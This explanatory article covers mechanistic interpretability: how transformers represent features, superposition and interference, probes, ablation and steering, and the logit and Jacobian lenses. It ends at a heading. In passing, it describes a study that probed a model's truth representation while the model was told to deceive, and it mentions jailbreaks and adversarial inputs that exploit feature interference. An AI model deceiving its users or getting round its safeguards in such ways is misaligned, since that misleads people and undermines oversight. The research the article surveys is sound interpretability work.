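# Compressed Internal Features in AI Models: How to Find Them and Test Whether They Explain Outputs

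## Activations, features and the meanings of compression

Neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers, turn each input into long lists of numbers, transform those lists through a series of layers, and compute an output from the final list. Training sets the numerical weights that govern each step, but nobody specifies what the intermediate numbers represent. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability look for properties of the input and of the upcoming output that a network represents internally, and test whether those representations affect the output. Most of this work studies language models, most of which use the transformer architecture.

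### From a prompt to the next word

A tokenizer first splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word is one token, the prompt has five tokens. The model then looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still used in many experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and each embedding has 768 numbers.

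Each embedding starts a residual stream, a running vector at one token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At "is", the head takes the dot product of the query with the key at each of the five positions, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the five values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "is". If "France" receives most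 of the weight, the stream at "is" now carries information about France. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so its vector depends only on the text up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out.

The MLP step (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector into a much longer list of hidden units. The nonlinear function σ then acts on each unit; one common choice sets negative numbers to zero. W₂ maps the list back to the width of the stream, and the b terms are learned constants. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. In the example, an MLP might add a vector that favours "Paris".

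After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs again. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the embedding plus the sum of the layers' outputs. Researchers can use this sum to isolate the contribution of a single component.

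### Neurons, directions and features

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one piece of input, such as the residual stream at the token "is" after layer 8. An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. A neuron is one hidden unit of a layer, such as one entry of σ(W₁h + b₁), and its activation is a single number.

Early work studied neurons, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Attention heads have the same problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a network does not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers.

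A direction is a vector φ in activation space. If φ has length one, the dot product φ·h measures how far the activation h extends along it. Directions are more flexible units than neurons, since a neuron is the special case in which φ runs along one axis. The axes matter somewhat in the hidden layer of an MLP, because σ acts on each one separately. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, so a property may be represented along any direction there.

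A feature is a property of the input or of the coming output that a model represents internally, such as "this text is Spanish". Sharkey and colleagues find no satisfying formal definition in the literature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. By that definition, a direction that merely tracks Spanish text is only a candidate feature. Many papers call such a direction a feature before experiments have tested its causal role. Even when an experiment shows that a direction has a causal effect, the model may also represent the concept in other ways. For example, a single direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests while other structures that affect refusal remain unidentified.

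### What compression means

The word "compression" covers three different things in this literature, and a model can do one without the others.

A bottleneck passes data through a layer with fewer numbers than the input. The standard example is the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that an autoencoder succeeds by exploiting structure in the data. Many image generators work from this kind of compact latent code. The sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find features do the opposite and expand an activation into a longer list of numbers. A transformer doesn't fit the description of a bottleneck well. In GPT-2 small, the identities of five tokens become 5 × 768 = 3,840 numbers at every layer. The transformer narrows at the end, where the unembedding receives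 one vector regardless of the prompt's length.

Superposition means storing more features than an activation has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of colour in two dimensions. If red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), then (1, 1) can stand for purple, so two numbers represent three features. However, red and blue together produce the same activation as purple, which makes that activation ambiguous. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) measures the degree of superposition as the ratio of effective features to neurons, so five effective features in two neurons give a ratio of 2.5. When the ratio is above one, features must interfere with each other.

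The remaining sense is the discarding of detail that the task does not need. An MP3 file drops frequencies that people cannot hear, and Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that training a language model works in a similar way. They use a theory called the information bottleneck. Let X be the input, Z the model's internal representation of it, and Y the text to predict. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. The best representation minimises

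I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much predictive information is worth keeping. With β near zero, every input collapses to a single point. As β grows, Z keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y. Conklin and colleagues followed a model with 7 billion parameters, OLMo2 7B, through its training. Its representations first gained information about the text to come, and then slowly shed information about the input. Smaller models struggled to compress late in training. The theory has a contested history: earlier studies of simpler networks found that a compression phase can depend on the choice of nonlinear function, and that networks can generalise without one.

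Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that seems at first to contradict this account. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they showed that standard text-generating transformers almost surely give different prompts different activations at the last token. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights therefore fall outside that set with probability one, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move them into it. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions, meaning different prompts with the same activation. The proof does not cover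 models with quantized (rounded) numbers, and anyone can force a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Both results can hold because they use different standards for what counts as a difference between activations. Under the theorem, any difference counts, however small. Conklin and colleagues normalise each activation to unit length and assign it softly to random points on a sphere, which blurs fine differences. Information that a model "discards" in this sense may still be present in principle but hard to read. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) supports that reading. Simple classifiers could easily identify the current input token from the earliest layers, but their accuracy then fell, partly recovered, and fell again near the output.

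### From input to feature, and from feature to output

The mapping from input to feature determines which texts activate a feature, and the mapping from feature to output determines how changing the feature's strength affects the model's predictions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war when amplified. Its inputs and outputs together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

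The two mappings often differ more than that. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from each layer of two of Google's open Gemma-2 models. They multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding matrix to get the 20 tokens it most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the list's highest-ranked token in the model's predictions.

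One feature in layer 8 activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no recognisable effect. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced fluent text about hair. Across both models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. The output score does not measure any influence an early feature may have on the answer through later layers, by way of words that are not on the feature's list.

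A feature can track the input closely without affecting the output. Earlier layers write the property into the activation, but it affects the output only if a later layer or the unembedding reads it. Some information in the activation is left over from earlier processing. In other cases, a direction tracks a property because it tracks something correlated with that property. For example, a classifier that appears to detect parts of speech may be detecting word frequency.

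### Ablation, steering and swapping

To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers edit an activation partway through a run, then run the later layers on the edited version. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the feature direction is (1, 0). The feature's strength is their dot product, 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3.

Ablation removes the feature and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from (3, 1) gives (0, 1). If the output depends on the feature, it should change.

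Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs. If the direction is (1, 0) and the multiple is 2, the activation (3, 1) becomes (5, 1). Researchers often find the direction by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

A swap replaces the feature's value with its value on another prompt. If the other prompt produces the activation (−1, 4), the feature's value there is −1, and the edited activation is (−1, 1). The swap does not copy the 4 because that component does not lie along the feature's direction.

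The effect of each edit depends on how later layers use the activation. The table shows the score of one possible next word under two simple rules. One rule adds the activation's two numbers, and the other uses only the second.

| Operation | Activation | Score if the rule adds both numbers | Score if the rule uses only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Ablation | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
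| Steering by 2 | (5, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| Swap | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Under the second rule the feature has no effect at all, although anyone could read its value off the activation exactly.

Real models show a milder version of this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a labelled property from activations. The probe read truth from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They split the activations into many learned directions and ranked these by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Only 12 directions appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating directions that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating directions that ranked high only for alignment with the probe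 flipped 6%, and ablating random directions flipped 1%.

When the team chose directions on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared directions against 8.5% for the probe's own. The probe's directions therefore had some effect, though the evidence comes from one model and one task. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a related mismatch, in which models encode the direction of cause and effect but fail to express it in their yes/no answers.

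### Grades of evidence

Evidence about a feature comes in three grades, which differ in how much they can support.

Correlation is the weakest evidence. A feature correlates with a property if, in the examples examined, it is strong when the property is present and weak otherwise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its example. If activations at some layer correlate with a model's refusals, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. The correlation does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else that drives both.

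Prediction on new inputs is stronger evidence. A researcher settles on a claim about the feature, then checks whether the feature predicts the model's behaviour on examples not used to form the claim. This guards against coincidence, a serious risk when searching thousands of directions, because some will match almost any property by luck. However, a common cause could still produce both the feature and the behaviour. On the ladder of causal claims that Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, successful prediction is still on the lowest rung, association.

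Intervention is the strongest grade, in which changing the feature changes the output as predicted. The prediction matters because a hard enough push along any of many directions will disturb a model's text somehow, as the repeated "school" shows. A good test therefore specifies the expected change beforehand and compares it with the effect of random directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes both of the stronger grades in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, which must predict new examples and be testable by interventions.

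In the refusal example, a successful intervention shows only that editing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. The model may have other routes to refusal, and the edit may fail against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safeguards. An ablation that leaves the behaviour unchanged is also hard to interpret, because a redundant pathway can produce the same behaviour without the feature.

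## Accounts of how models pack features

The right tool for finding features depends on the form they take. If each feature has its own neuron, researchers can read the neurons one at a time. If a layer has no more features than dimensions and keeps them at right angles, rotating the axes will separate them. If it has more features than dimensions, no rotation can separate them all, and researchers need a method such as a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation using a few directions from a large overlapping set. A feature that follows a curve takes up several directions. Other information may not lie along fixed directions, in which case linear probes and steering can miss it.

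### The linear representation hypothesis

Most methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, under which an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ

where x is the input, ρⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j in that input, and wⱼ is the feature's direction. If "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "formal" has (0, 1), a text with strengths 2 and 1 has the activation (2, 1). The strengths themselves can be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

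*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates this claim from a second one, that later layers can read each feature linearly, for example with a dot product. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives an example in which the first claim holds but the second fails. One feature adds 1 to a number, and another subtracts 1 from the same number. A result of 1 or −1 identifies the active feature, but 0 can mean that both are active or that neither is. If both features are rarely active, a decoder that uses a ReLU (the function that sets negative numbers to zero) recovers them almost perfectly. The best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is absent.

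The second claim can also hold without the first. Suppose the two numbers of an activation measure "furry" and "large", and "bear" is the direction halfway between them. A dot product can read all three. But the activation (1, 1) equals "furry" plus "large", and it also equals "bear" at strength √2, so adding all three counts everything twice and gives (2, 2). If some later layers use the attributes and others use the animal, no single list of features will match what every layer reads.

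Even when a weighted sum is the right description, many dictionaries (sets of directions) may reproduce the same activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that the true dictionary can be distinguished by how few features it uses per input. The proof assumes that each activation uses at most K features and that the data include enough combinations of them. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that efficiently trades off its size against the number of features per input must use at least 2K features for some inputs. Finding two different dictionaries that were equally small and used equally few features per input would contradict the theory.

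### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to pass n features through d dimensions, with d smaller than n, and recover them on the other side. Each artificial feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. To read that feature, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a learned constant and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features.

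Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions have length one and are 120° apart. The dot product of any two directions is then cos 120° = −½. With b set to zero, the readings are as follows.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

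The model recovers a single active feature exactly, because the ReLU removes its negative interference with the other features. When two features are active, they weaken each other, and the model outputs ½ for each. When three are active, they cancel completely and produce the same activation as an empty input, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active independently with probability p. The simplest alternative gives two features a dimension each and ignores the third, for an average squared error of p. At p = 0.01, the triangle's average error is about 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring a feature. At p = 0.5, the triangle's error is higher, at 0.56 compared with 0.5.

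The trained networks showed the same dependence on sparsity. When a network had two dimensions for five features of different importance and the data was dense, it represented the two most important features at right angles and left out the rest. As the features became sparser, networks represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never overlapped features, because without it the interference from an extra feature always outweighs the benefit of representing it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly peculiar to the toy model.

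### Interference in thousands of dimensions

A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, which allows much smaller overlaps than ½. Two random directions of length one have a dot product of about 1/√d, with either sign. If k features are active at strength 1, the reading of an inactive feature is a sum of k such overlaps. Random signs partly cancel, so the sum grows as √k rather than k, and the noise is about

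√k × 1/√d = √(k/d)

With k = 100 and d = 4,096, this gives 0.16, compared with a reading of about 1 for an active feature.

Sparsity lets a model represent large numbers of features, because the noise in each reading grows with the number of features active at once. If the noise is 0.16 and follows a bell curve, and any reading above 0.5 counts as active, about 90 out of 128,000 inactive features will pass by accident. With 25 active features, the noise falls to 0.08 and practically none will pass, but with 1,000 it rises to 0.49 and the readings are nearly useless.

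The total number of features does not appear in the formula and matters much less. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial features, calculates that interference between pairs of features shrinks as 1/√d but grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Packing 16,384 features into 768 dimensions therefore gives about as much interference as packing a billion into roughly 2,000. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, whose unembedding matrix computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions. The same paper notes that an attacker can craft inputs that activate combinations of features never produced by natural data, and that these combinations may cause large interference.

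According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². A non-linear method that searches for the sparsest explanation can do this with a width roughly proportional to k. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) explains that the k² requirement comes from requiring the map to work on all sparse inputs, so it need not apply to typical ones. For a fixed number of active features, the number of available features can still grow exponentially with width, even if later layers read them linearly.

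### Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. If two features in a two-neuron layer lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both, even though the directions are at right angles and rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own axis. Shi and colleagues also describe networks with enough neurons for every feature, in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because researchers fail to recognise the one coherent property it tracks.

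Prieto and colleagues define superposition by directions rather than neurons. A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can still recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. Recovering more features than dimensions this way would be much stronger evidence of superposition than a list of neurons that are hard to interpret. If researchers could explain everything a layer does with no more directions than it has dimensions, all at right angles to each other, they would not need superposition to describe that layer. The recent claim that a model's own neurons are already interpretable would, if correct, weaken the case for superposition.

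### Evidence from trained language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used superposition to explain why wider models predict text better. They modified the toy model to control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the error came from features the network left out, so it depended heavily on how common those features were. With strong overlap, the network represented every feature and the error came from interference. Squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the network's width, so doubling the width roughly halved the error across a wide range of feature frequencies.

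They then examined four families of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. The overlaps between rows of the unembedding matrix also shrank roughly as predicted.

This comparison treats tokens as the features, so it gives little direct information about concepts in the middle layers. The exponent could also have another cause, and Shi and colleagues regard the mechanism as unsettled. If models trained to have much less overlap followed the same curve, interference could not be the explanation.

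In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for signs that models also compute with overlapping features. Every active feature causes small false readings in others, and these would build up from layer to layer unless the network suppressed them. A network that suppresses them should respond more to a push along a feature direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of features.

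To test this, they rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, kept their length fixed, and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect. For each pair of directions, they found how far they had to push before the response crossed a threshold, first along each direction alone and then along mixtures. They fitted the results with

(a/a₀)ᵖ + (b/b₀)ᵖ = 1

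Here a and b are the components of a mixed push at the threshold, and a₀ and b₀ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. Once the two directions are put on the same scale, a mixture needs the same push as a single direction if p = 2, and a larger push if p is greater than 2. A response with p = 2 can single out at most d directions, which is too few for superposition.

The candidate directions came mainly from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These directions gave p of about 2.3, and the result held in six models. Random directions and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave about 2. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40, so an even mixture needs a push only about 6% larger than a single direction does.

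The gap is small, though imperfect candidate directions would make it look smaller than it is. In a toy model with known features, p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from the true ones. Alternatively, later layers may produce the result by pulling unusual activations back towards the region that ordinary text occupies, without treating features individually. If directions established as features by other means gave p = 2, that would be evidence against the kind of error correction that computing in superposition requires.

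### Features that occur together

The √(k/d) estimate assumes that overlaps are random, but features in real text are correlated. Elhage and colleagues had already found that their networks placed correlated features at right angles when there was room and close together otherwise. Features that rarely occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

Prieto and colleagues studied this with real word statistics. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each passage. They then trained the same kind of autoencoder to compress and recover these lists. Its reading for word i is

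x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

In the standard account, the middle sum is noise. But if "December" and "Christmas" often occur together and have similar directions, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas" in passages where "Christmas" is likely to appear. When "Christmas" does not appear, a negative bias bᵢ and the ReLU can suppress the false reading.

The autoencoder recovered almost none of the variance of the word "Beatles" when the word appeared alone, but more than half in real passages. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. The names of the months formed a circle because each month occurs most often with its neighbours in the calendar. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect), although no two of their directions were at right angles.

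This arrangement was most common in narrow networks and in those trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about one for each feature, so the squared weights add up to about n, the number of features. Exploiting correlations can reduce that total to about d, the number of dimensions. Both methods appeared in a network with 800 dimensions, where the 522 most frequent words could be read linearly by the chosen standard, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear decoder.

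A cluster of similar directions may therefore reflect which words occur together, rather than a category the model uses. These experiments used word lists and small autoencoders, so they show that co-occurrence can produce such clusters, but not that it does so in language models. The account predicts that the geometry of a language model's features follows the statistics of its training text. This prediction would fail if related features overlapped no more than unrelated ones with the same frequencies.

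### Circles, curves and maps

Some properties have values with an order, and a single on/off direction suits them badly. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the two ends are far apart although the days are neighbours. A circle avoids this. If t runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, each day can sit at

(cos(2πt/7), sin(2πt/7))

and moving forward two days means rotating by about 103°. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind for days and months in language models. Editing a model's position on the circle changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

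Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. A curve fits more length into a limited range than a straight line does, so neighbouring counts can be further apart and easier to distinguish. Researchers call such curves, and similar surfaces, feature manifolds.

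These shapes contradict the simpler assumption that each concept has exactly one direction, but not necessarily the linear representation hypothesis. The sine and cosine of an angle can each have a direction, and the activation can still be a weighted sum of directions.

Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle for the months from co-occurrence alone, so finding a circle is not enough to determine why it formed. They therefore distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is present, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. Value-coding features should produce the shape even when the inputs are uncorrelated.

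To demonstrate this, they trained a network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once. A linear probe could then predict the map coordinates of cities it had not seen, with an R² of 0.98. When they replaced everything in the embeddings except the map coordinates with average values, accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, accuracy fell to 22%, which indicates that the network was using the coordinates to compute its answers.

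The same kind of editing can test whether later layers of a language model use a curve found in its activations. Moving an activation along the curve should shift the answer to a neighbouring value, while moving it in a straight line across the middle should produce a weaker or confused answer. If the straight path works just as well, the curve may describe the activations without being what later layers use.

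### Non-linear encodings

Some information may exist only in combinations of features. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) gives the example of "surprise", which suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". A sum of separate directions for the words might leave out that interaction.

Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the open model OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict what the autoencoder had missed. The second network could add the autoencoder's features with new weights and multiply pairs of them. Together, the two operations reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%. Addition accounted for 95.5% of the improvement and multiplication for 4.5%.

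Most of what the autoencoder missed was therefore still linear in its features, and a larger dictionary might have captured it. Training all the parts together reduced the error by 41.3% compared with a standard autoencoder, but that reduction also combines linear and non-linear contributions. Editing one of the non-linear features had different effects on formal and emotional vocabulary, and these effects were not additive, so the products may affect behaviour despite their small share.

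Elhage and colleagues expected non-linear encodings to be rare because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, which read directions easily. The case for non-linear encodings would be stronger if the products still helped with a larger linear dictionary. If they stopped helping, the apparent interactions were probably features missing from the smaller dictionary.

### The information bottleneck

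The information bottleneck describes which information a model keeps, not the shape in which it keeps it. It favours the representation Z that minimises I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z), so Z contains little information about the input X beyond what helps predict the coming text Y. If two wordings of a question require the same continuation, a model that follows this principle should represent them similarly. Conklin and colleagues found that OLMo2 7B slowly lost information about its input during training, which fits this account.

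One objection is that the formula gives the same value for a standard transformer whatever it has learned. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always have different activations in these models, so each activation identifies its prompt exactly. I(X;Z) then equals all the information in the prompt, and I(Y;Z) equals I(Y;X). Any compression that researchers measure depends on how they blur the activations first, and different methods may give different results. Some simpler networks also generalise well without compressing.

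The account also doesn't specify whether to look for directions, curves or something else, because any reversible transformation of the activations leaves the mutual information unchanged. It is therefore compatible with superposition, since a model could discard irrelevant detail and store the rest along overlapping directions.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, applied a related trade-off to categories such as birds and furniture. They grouped language models' representations of words into clusters and compared these with human judgements from classic psychology experiments. They scored each set of clusters by

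I(X;C) + β·distortion

where X is the item, C is its cluster, and distortion measures how much the items within a cluster differ. A low score means that the clusters are simple and lose little detail.

The models' clusters matched human categories well above chance, but captured little of their finer structure, such as people's judgement that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The clusters also scored better on the trade-off than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models are biased towards statistical compression, while human concepts keep distinctions that are useful in other ways. The study compared how words group together, so it does not show that those groups affect a model's answers.

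The bottleneck account would be hard to defend if the models that predicted text best also kept the most irrelevant detail about their input, and if this held under several reasonable ways of blurring activations. Finding some irrelevant detail in a model would not be enough to reject the account, because the account describes an optimum that training may only approach.

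## Finding directions from inputs and from outputs

If features lie along directions, researchers have to find those directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. They can start from inputs, by labelling texts and looking for a direction that separates the groups. They can also start from outputs, by computing which direction at a given layer makes each word in the vocabulary more likely. Both approaches take little compute because they don't require training a large dictionary of features.

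### Probes and differences of means

To find a direction for "this text is Spanish", a researcher runs the model on Spanish and English texts and records one activation h for each. A linear probe then estimates the probability that a text is Spanish:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the vector w and the constant b so that p(h) is close to 1 for Spanish texts and close to 0 for English ones. The candidate direction is w.

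The difference of means, a common source of steering directions, is simpler:

v = mean(h for Spanish texts) − mean(h for English texts)

Suppose the Spanish texts have the activations (3, 1) and (3, 5), and the English texts have (1, 0) and (1, 4). The averages are (3, 3) and (1, 2), so v = (2, 1). Training the probe instead pushes w towards the direction (1, 0), because the first number separates the languages perfectly, while the second varies by 4 within each language. With w = (4, 0) and b = −8, the probe gives each Spanish text a 98% probability of being Spanish and each English text 2%.

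Suppose later layers choose the language of the reply from the second number alone. Steering along the probe's direction, (1, 0), will then have no effect, even though the probe classifies every text correctly. Steering along the difference of means, (2, 1), will work because it changes the second number. But the difference of means also includes incidental differences between the texts, so if the Spanish texts happened to be longer, it would partly be a direction for length.

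The main weakness of probes, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is that they may recover information that the model encodes but does not use. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied is a partial example.

Choosing texts carefully reduces the problem of incidental differences. To find a vector for an unstated concept such as China, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts in their set. Anything specific to one clue or question tends to average out. This does not guarantee that the model uses the resulting direction, and the researcher still has to know which concept to look for.

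### The logit lens

Methods that start from outputs cover the whole vocabulary at once. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to an activation from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual prediction. At an earlier layer, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

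The logit lens works well near the end of a model, where few additions to the activation remain. Earlier layers may store a concept along a different direction from the one the unembedding W_U reads. Suppose W_U reads "spider" along (1, 0) and "eight" along (0, 1), but a middle layer stores "spider" along (0, 1) and later layers swap the two axes. For the activation (0, 2), the logit lens gives "eight" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0, even though the activation represents "spider". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

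The tuned lens is meant to correct this by training a linear map (plus a constant) at each layer to match the model's final prediction. However, the map can learn that activations containing "spider" usually come before the answer "8", and output "8" before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer like this, and considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for studying intermediate steps.

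### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. In the J-lens, the input is the activation at one layer and the output is the residual stream at the final layer.

The first step is to run the model on a prompt and choose a layer ℓ and a token position t. A small change to the activation there passes through the remaining layers and can affect the final vector at t and, through attention, at every later position t′. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, gives the Jacobian for each pair of positions.

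The next step averages these matrices over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This produces one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix, apply the usual final steps and rank the words by score:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

In the spider example, the correct J_ℓ swaps the two axes, turning (0, 2) into (2, 0), which W_U maps to "spider". If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

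On a single prompt, the Jacobian reflects both a general tendency to produce a word and the concept's particular role in that prompt. Averaging over prompts removes the prompt-specific effects and keeps the general tendency. The readout therefore lists words that the activation makes more likely across many contexts, even if the model is not about to produce any of them.

Including later positions in the Jacobian also matters. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Anthropic asked to review the work, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well appear a few words later, and a Jacobian that includes later positions can pick up this effect. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted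 to a single output position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

Fitting the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, where d is the width of the residual stream. With a width of 4,096, 1,000 prompts require about four million backward passes. According to Nanda, ten prompts worked almost as well in the original paper's tests. Once researchers have the matrix, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

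### Why the average Jacobian differs from a regression

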